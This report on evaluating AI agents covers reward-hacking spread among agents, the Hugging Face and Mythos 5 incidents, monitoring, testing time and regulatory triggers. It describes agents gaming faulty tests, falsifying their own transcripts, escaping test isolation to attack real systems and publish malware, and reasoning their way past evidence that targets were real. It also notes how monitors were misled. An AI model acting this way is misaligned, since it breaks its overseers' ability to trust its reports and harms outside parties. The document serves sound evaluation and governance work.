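Evaluators usually test agents alone, but companies increasingly run them in teams that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to find out whether they learn to cheat from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

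| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A shared record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the record marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In the same networks, no cheating neighbour | 2% |

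The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but other agents still copied the cheats they had seen. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and a cheat also gives them working code for a test they couldn't otherwise pass. Vaid's results support both explanations.

Agents could also start cheating without an example. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members whose record was empty and whose instructions lacked that sentence. An evaluator could easily include that sentence in a task description without thinking.

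Warnings helped if they came early. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning and only 2 after a second warning. Once the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. There, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. This effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes, and none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on their second problem.

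Cheating rates differed a lot between models, even those from the same developer. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, compared with 58% of those running GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the 94% isn't an estimate of how often teams cheat at work.

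The results give evaluators a good reason to test agents in teams if customers will use them that way. When the aim is to measure a single agent, each run needs its own files and services. If the agents in six runs can read each other's work, the runs aren't independent, and a confidence interval that assumes independence will be too narrow.

### When agents leave the test

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined the attack.

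The agents involved had often received impossible tasks, in which the software flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. They quickly found a general way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

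Agents also tried to alter the transcripts of their own runs. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained false entries, all on a small scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The main model was unreleased, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

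The investigation is good evidence about what the agents did, but it doesn't assess OpenAI's precautions, which were outside its scope. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 very long transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. METR also disclosed that it made some decisions about the report's wording partly because it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

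Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

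The company was slow to find these cases. One happened in January 2026 but was discovered only in August, after an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its assessment of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models said. In its fuller assessment, it identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. Its tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

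UK AISI had a separate incident with Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access in this case, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. It says no real-world harm resulted.

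### What the incidents show about isolation

An instruction can't isolate an agent from the internet. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Someone should therefore try to reach the internet from inside the environment before a run, and again after every change to the environment. When a partner supplies the test, the organisation that runs the model should do this check itself.

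The Hugging Face case shows that an evaluator also has to isolate agents from one another and from the scoring system. Agents in separate environments can still communicate if they share a service where they can leave messages. The evaluator should keep the official transcript where the agent can't change it, because a false transcript undermines every later review.

Broken tasks create security risks as well as unfair scores. Impossible tasks led many of OpenAI's agents to look for ways to cheat. In another of the Institute's tests, an error made the task impossible, and a model tried so persistently to reach the evaluation systems that it set off a security alert. Confirming that each task has a legitimate solution removes one reason for an agent to leave the test environment. A run should also stop automatically when an agent has made no progress for a long time, since each run in Anthropic's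 incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

None of this depends on predicting how the model will behave. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), evaluation environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [models] behave as expected".

Live monitoring is a second layer of protection. Typically, one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Other monitors, which read the reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor should get its facts about the environment from the evaluator, not the agent under test.

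### Telling a model that its surroundings are simulated

An evaluator measuring hacking ability has a reason to tell the model that its targets are simulated, because a model that believes they are real may refuse to attack them and score below its actual ability. But telling the model this makes its behaviour much harder to interpret, and is dangerous if the targets turn out to be real.

The three main models in Anthropic's incidents handled the conflicting evidence differently. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the record to make this less plausible, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it realised the mistake. Its stopping may have been luck, because it continued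 in most of Anthropic's reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it.

The false statement therefore can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the Institute's incident and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes in its reasoning that everything is simulated.

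This recommendation is right, and it means evaluators should treat good and bad behaviour differently. When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour may be an act, but its bad behaviour shows at least that it will do harm once it has convinced itself that nothing is real. Mythos 5 could convince itself of that against strong evidence. The test doesn't show how often a model would do such harm in ordinary use. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% to the real world.

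Clear limits on what an agent may attack are more useful than a general assurance that nothing is real. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An evaluator should therefore list the permitted targets and state that everything else is off limits, even if the agent can reach it. If the instructions also describe the environment as a simulation, someone should first confirm that it is one.

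### A checklist for a reported result

- How often did the model raise the possibility of a test, and did the evaluator measure whether this changed its behaviour? Without that comparison, a finding of good behaviour applies only to situations that look like tests.
- If the model scored below a threshold, did anyone check for deliberate underperformance? The report should say whether the evaluator could read the model's full reasoning and train a copy of it.
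- Who reviewed the runs flagged for cheating, and did they also read a random sample of the unflagged passes?
- What is the score with cheating runs counted as failures, and what is it with them counted as successes? If the two lead to different decisions, the test hasn't settled the matter.
- Has someone confirmed that every task has a legitimate solution?
- Could the agents reach one another, the scoring system or the internet? A configuration file is weaker evidence than an attempt to get out.
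- What did the instructions say about permitted targets and simulation, and was it true?
- Did the evaluator keep the transcripts where the agents couldn't edit them?
- Could the developer block or change the findings? OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

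## Fitting the tests in before release

Even a test with no cheating and no leaks has to finish before the developer releases the model, and in recent cases outside evaluators have had about two weeks. They can repeat short tasks many times in that period, but when each run lasts a day or more, they can test much less of what an agent might do. They also miss what the model does inside the company beforehand and for customers afterwards.

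### Why long runs are harder to cover

A longer run can go in more directions. If an agent had two reasonable choices at every step, there would be about a thousand possible paths after 10 steps and over a billion after 30. Most of these paths have similar outcomes, so an evaluator doesn't need to see them all, but nobody knows beforehand which few lead to dangerous ones.

An early mistake can also cause damage much later. Suppose the login-page agent misreads a setting in its first few minutes and mistakes the live customer database for a test copy. Nothing goes wrong until the ninth hour, when it deletes the "test" records to tidy up. An evaluator who stopped the run after two hours would have judged the agent's work careful. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, warns that a minor early error can cascade in this way and recommends judging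 the agent's steps as well as its final output.

The result may also depend on tools, data or people that the test didn't include. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and files. An outsider could send a specially written email that might lead the assistant to expose private data, without the user clicking on anything. A test that used only ordinary emails would have missed the flaw, which Microsoft has since patched.

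### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of making an error that it doesn't correct. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is 1 − 0.999^n. That comes to about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

Agents that catch and correct their own errors do better, because only uncorrected errors count. An agent that errs in 1% of its steps and catches nine errors out of ten has the 0.1% rate of uncorrected errors above. If it catches 99 out of 100, its chance of an uncorrected error over 1,000 steps falls from 63% to about 10%, although it makes as many mistakes as before. Running a program's tests after every edit is one way to catch errors. Catching an error doesn't help if nobody can undo it, as when an agent sends a payment to the wrong account.

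Real errors aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil twenty steps in a row. At the same average error rate, clustering leaves more runs free of errors and makes the bad runs worse, so the 63% is an illustration rather than a forecast. The figure does fit what Kwa and colleagues observed in 2025, that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

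### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an evaluator watches 1,000 runs and sees no harmful act. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Over a million uses, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 harmful acts.

To rule out a rate above one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million clean runs. GPT-5.6-sol cost $21 per task on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, and at that price the runs would cost $63 million.

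Longer runs make the problem worse when testing time is fixed. The table assumes that the evaluator has 1,000 hours of agent running time and observes no harm during that time.

| Length of each run | Number of runs | Highest harmful rate still possible (95% confidence) | Cases in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10 hours | 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 40 hours | 25 | 11% | 110,000 |

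The evaluator has watched the same number of hours in each row, so the limit on harm per hour hardly changes. But a customer who hands over a 40-hour job takes on the risk of all 40 hours. The evaluator has also seen only 25 runs reach their final hours, when delayed damage would appear.

These limits hold only if the test runs resemble real use, which is doubtful when a model suspects it is being tested. Evaluators can find rare problems faster by setting up situations that make them more likely, such as by planting a malicious email in the inbox. If harmful acts are 50 times as common in such situations, 1,000 runs will reveal problems that the same number of ordinary runs would almost certainly miss. Evaluators learn what can go wrong, but they can't estimate from these runs how often it will happen in real use.

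### Testing time and the pace of releases

METR needs at least one to two weeks for its standard suite, and week-long tasks take longer. An agent five times as fast as a person would need 40 hours for one of the 200-hour tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used. Evaluators can run many copies at once, but they may not learn until hour 30 that a missing file has spoiled the task, and then they have to fix it and start again. Ten working days leave time for about seven such rounds, not counting the time needed to read the results.

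New models arrive almost as quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Three weeks later, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of the next model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after that. METR warns that it may skip some models because its capacity is limited. In the spring, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

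METR has coped partly by asking narrower questions. For Opus 5.5, it used five tasks and focused on whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR didn't try to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

For Mythos 5 in June, METR chose a minimal set of tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's ability, but the model did too well on them to establish one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on its own results, earlier trends, and a small amount of information from Anthropic. When a short test doesn't find a model's limit, the evaluator depends more on information from the developer.

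### What outside evaluators had to work with

METR had ten business days of access for both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but others had less. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some evaluators said in July that they were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. These limits can matter as much as the number of days. If only 20 runs are allowed at a time and each takes ten hours, 1,000 runs take about three weeks.

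Evaluators have sometimes had better access to the model's written reasoning. METR could read it for Mythos 5.1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the raw reasoning, the final model, a "railfree" version, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). Even with this access, METR couldn't get a usable time horizon, because the model cheated so often.

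Evaluators have had less freedom to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. For Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The sign-off keeps METR from appearing to endorse claims it rejects, but readers can't tell what Anthropic's edits removed. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to "stay on their good side" because companies grant access voluntarily. He attributes the short testing periods and limited access to this voluntary arrangement.

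Developers can also withdraw voluntary access, even from a government evaluator. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had given US organisations early access to the model but declined to give it to the UK AI Security Institute. It was the first time the Institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the Institute until the US had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that pre-release access would continue, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). The Institute did test Mythos 5.2 before its release.

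### Release is one checkpoint among several

Testing before release works well for products such as cars, which mainly endanger their users. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful AI model is different because it can harm the public before it is released. Thieves might steal the weights, employees might misuse the model, or an agent might sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the developer's control. The risk of theft begins as soon as the weights exist and remains even when the model is switched off.

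Developers use their models for serious work before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new model had already helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early version on 23 September, 47 days before the release. Unreleased models can also do damage. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one. In its August risk report, Anthropic treats catastrophic harm from misaligned models as more likely to come from its own use than from customers' use.

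Other changes come only after release. A new scaffold can change how well an old model performs, as GPT-4o's results on METR's two platforms showed. EchoLeak depended on a language model's connection to a user's email, and tests of the model alone wouldn't have included that connection.

Users also combine agents in ways the model's developer never set up. Qi and colleagues include a case study of security failures involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Moltbook, a website where such agents post messages to each other. Vaid's experiments better show how much a group can matter, because testing one agent at a time would have missed most of the cheating.

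### Spreading the tests out

**Testing during training.** Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model will do harm during training or internal tests, so outside testing has to start then. Early testing also gives evaluators more time. The main limit is that the model keeps changing. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation of its own assessment that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". An evaluator can run the full suite on an early version and repeat a random fifth of it on the final one. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the early results no longer apply. Early tests need the same isolation as later ones.

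**Tests for internal use.** METR recommends, at a minimum, testing for dangerous capabilities before a company's staff start using a model widely. Anthropic has a review process for this stage. The company's monitoring needs testing too, since it has to catch whatever the review misses. METR's *Updates* describe two such exercises, in which outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and then OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities in both. These findings show that the exercises are worthwhile, but also that neither company should have relied on its monitors alone. Developers produce new internal versions too often to run a full evaluation on each.

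Evaluators can also assess a whole company at intervals instead of trying to keep up with every model. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) set out a plan to do this. This approach suits internal use well, because the company's security and monitoring matter as much as any one model. But a report can quickly become outdated. METR's first, covering February and March 2026, was published on 19 May, and three weeks later METR was reporting on Mythos 5.

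**Staged release.** A developer can give a model to a few users first, or give different users different versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the second approach. The two are the same model, but Fable is open to everyone and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. This approach makes deliberate misuse harder but also blocks some harmless requests. It does little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong records during an ordinary job.

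Releasing to a small group first deals better with accidents. If 0.3% of uses caused harm, the first 10,000 uses would produce about 30 harmful cases, and a developer that noticed and stopped would avoid almost all of the 3,000 expected in a million uses. However, a problem that occurs once in 100,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in that first stage. A staged release also can't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back.

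**Monitoring after release.** An agent works with customers' own tools, data and colleagues only once it is in use, so monitoring can find failures that no laboratory test would reproduce. By then, however, someone may already have been harmed. The developer may also be unable to see what happened, because privacy rules prevent staff from reading the records or because the agent runs on a customer's computers. Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, which let an investigator tell whether anyone, including the agent, has altered the record.

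**Retesting when the scaffold changes.** Repeating the full suite after every software update would be wasteful, so an organisation should decide in advance which changes require it. Good candidates are adding a tool that can take irreversible actions, adding a new source of text written by outsiders, setting a higher limit on run length, and letting agents share memory. For smaller changes, a fixed set of perhaps 20 tasks is enough to catch an obvious drop or jump in scores. However, the organisation changing the scaffold is often a customer, who may not know what the developer tested or have the money to repeat the tests.

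### The case for lighter testing

Harder tests cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before the first run, and timing human experts on week-long tasks would cost millions more. A large developer can afford this, but if every developer had to pay for it, smaller ones might have to give up, including some whose models pose little danger.

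Delaying a release also has drawbacks. A hospital waits longer for a better scheduling agent, and a security team waits longer for a model that would have found the hole in its software. Many updates are small, and if the previous version was far below every threshold and the new one is slightly faster and cheaper, repeating the full suite will probably reveal nothing. The time would be better spent testing the model with a new tool or in an unusual customer environment.

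The argument about cost is stronger than the argument about delay. Evaluators can do much of their work while the developer is still finishing the model, as METR did with Mythos 5.2. Even if every release had to wait a fixed two weeks, customers would get each model two weeks later, but the delay would not grow from one model to the next.

Lighter testing makes sense for small updates to agents whose actions people can check and undo, but much less for a model near a threshold. METR's quick test of Mythos 5, for example, failed to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. A developer that starts with a short test should commit beforehand to running a longer one if the model passes nearly everything.

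## Signals and thresholds governments can use to require further checks

A developer can promise to run a longer test whenever a model does too well on a short one. A government can make such a promise binding by setting a trigger, which is the level of a signal at which someone must report, test or restrict a model. Some signals are available before a model exists, and others only after an agent has caused damage. No law in force in December 2026 uses a time horizon as its trigger.

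### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | What it tracks | Who can measure it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The scale of training, as a rough guide to ability | The developer, with rough checks by cloud companies | Train a small model on a larger one's answers |
| Measured ability | What an agent can finish alone | The developer, or an outside evaluator with access | Make little effort at elicitation, or train the model to fail certain tasks |
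| Tools and permissions | Granted autonomy | Anyone who can read the settings and logs | Ship strict defaults that users can switch off |
| Scale of use | How many people a fault could reach | The developer and its resellers | Sell through intermediaries, whose customers don't register |
| Internal deployment | AI's part in building the next model | The developer, unless it lets others in | Describe wide use by staff as a trial |
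| Incidents | Harm and near misses | Developers, victims and whistleblowers | Avoid searching the logs |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 29 days to perform 10^25. A developer can calculate this before training starts, so a compute threshold gives more notice than any other trigger. But compute is a poor guide to autonomy. Epoch AI estimates that the first GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and METR put its time horizon at 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 is almost certainly above 10^25 too, with a horizon about 200 times as long. A threshold of 10^25 was therefore crossed years too early to be a useful signal of autonomy, and it now covers many ordinary models. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance news site, reported that Epoch AI had counted more than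 30 models above it by May 2026. A compute threshold can also trigger checks too late, because better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations.

Measured ability is closer to what governments want to know, but the result depends on who runs the test. Developers want a high score when selling a model but a low one when trying to stay below a legal threshold. The trigger is met too early if the model has trained on similar tasks, and too late if the evaluator fails to bring out its full ability. An agent can also pass most replication tests and still be likely to fail in a real attempt. A trigger set at passing half of the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests would therefore have been met early, which is acceptable if it leads only to more testing. Waiting until an agent copies itself from start to finish would leave no time to prepare.

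A trigger based on tools and permissions suits products better than models. If it covers every agent that can run code, it requires checks too early, because so many agents can. Checks also come too late when a customer adds a payment tool after the developer has finished testing. A narrower trigger would be easier to enforce, such as requiring a company to repeat its tests before giving an agent a new way to take irreversible actions. Other developers, and even other agents, could also use the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose to see how much freedom an agent has.

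The scale of use matters most for accidents. If 10,000 businesses each give an agent 100 tasks a month, a fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks will cause about ten failures a month. A user count is nearly useless for judging the risk of replication or sabotage, because a single copy of the agent could do either. User counts also rise only after release, and a threshold based on them would also cover popular products that can do little harm.

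A model deployed internally can speed up research or damage a company's systems before the model has any customers. Governments could require further checks once agents can change training code or start large training runs without a person's approval. This would be a better trigger than any staff use of a new model, which would cover everything the leading developers build. Only the developer knows when agents can do this, so the rule needs inspections or protection for employees who report violations.

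Incidents are the most concrete evidence, but they usually come last. A threshold based on them can also be triggered too early if every blocked action counts as a near miss. Reporting deadlines typically start when the company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't check for incidents has nothing to report, and one that checks late, as Anthropic did, reports late. Even when a company discovers an incident promptly, regulators may not be the first to hear. Brando Benifei, who led work on the EU's AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

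### The European Union

The EU has the broadest set of triggers in force. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this category once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission and bears the burden of proof if it argues that its model is an exception.

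The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold of 10^25 operations. The criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act include the model's "level of autonomy", the tools it can use and its number of registered users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The Commission says in its published answers to questions about agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. But Annex XIII gives no scale for autonomy and no level at which the Commission must act. Under recital 111 of the Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities, a standard that 10^25 operations no longer meets for agents.

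The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains more detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, though the Act's duties also apply to those who don't sign. Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

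For each of these risks, a signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It also estimates when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It runs light tests at trigger points during development, such as reaching a certain amount of compute or gaining access to new tools. Before release, it fully assesses the model, with a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later improvements. It must also tell the Commission's AI Office how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

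A material change after release, such as new tools or more computing power at run time, can require a new assessment. If the change is deliberate, the developer has to finish the assessment before offering the changed model to customers. It also updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for models that haven't changed, will soon be replaced or are similar to ones already judged safe.

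These rules cover most of the signals in the table, but each company chooses its own tiers and margins, so two companies with equally capable models could reach different conclusions. The AI Office can challenge a weak choice, but the Code sets no number for it to enforce. A model that a company keeps entirely in-house may also fall outside the Act, which applies to those "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", in the wording reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

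Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate these models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In July the Commission adopted procedural rules covering its access to models, including through APIs (Sorainen, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

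*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act on 27 July 2026, so some older summaries of the Act are now wrong. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment didn't delay the duties on general-purpose models.

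The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI also gave the AI Office sole oversight of systems built by the developer of the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). That should include agents such as Claude Code and Codex. If another company builds a hospital scheduling agent on the same model, national authorities will usually be responsible. By March, only eight EU countries had told the Commission which office to contact, according to Yicai.

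### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its most extensive requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

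| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
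| In effect | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California's SB 53 has one of the few legal provisions aimed at internal deployment. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on "another reasonable schedule". If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.8 between quarterly summaries. The summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't give the state access to the models to check the summaries' accuracy.

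Its definition of an incident is narrower than the EU Code's. Late in the process, legislators limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident if it causes death or injury. If an agent breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the break-in might count only under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. The EU Code requires a serious cyberattack to be reported within five days whether or not anyone is hurt.

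The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. Lawsuits could raise the cost of an incident in the United States. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A lawsuit can reveal internal records that no report would contain, but it comes after the damage and may take years.

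### Washington, London and Beijing

An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An agent working at five times human speed could finish about eighteen 200-hour tasks in 30 days, one after another. That period is longer than the ten working days METR has had, but the extra time helps only if the government gets the full 30 days.

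The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these interventions amount to licensing in practice.

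No law requires a developer to apply for permission, which formally supports the government's position. But a developer that has seen a rival lose two products has a strong reason to wait for approval, so for the few largest companies the effect is similar to a legal requirement. Unlike a normal licensing system, the arrangement also has no published standard, so developers can't tell which test result would lead to a restriction, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats similar models alike. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

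The UK relies on technical expertise more than legal power. Developers give its AI Security Institute access voluntarily. The institute's findings influence developers and other governments, but a poor result doesn't automatically block a release or trigger further checks.

China requires checks before some AI services are released, but not checks for autonomy. Since August 2023, public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have needed a security assessment and a filing with regulators. An agent used only inside a company can fall outside these rules. A government-backed safety framework from 2025 discusses loss of control but isn't binding. In November 2026, according to the news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

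### A worked example with a 16-hour trigger

Suppose a law requires outside testing of any model with a 50% time horizon above 16 hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The law would require testing of this model if it used the upper bound of the interval, but not if it used the central estimate.

The interval suggests roughly a 37% chance that the model's true horizon was above 16 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 12 to 66 hours is ln(66/12), or 1.70. If errors on this scale are normally distributed, that distance is 1.96 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.87. The distance from 12 to 16 hours is 0.29, or a third of a standard deviation. The interval leaves out errors in the human times, so the 37% figure is even less certain.

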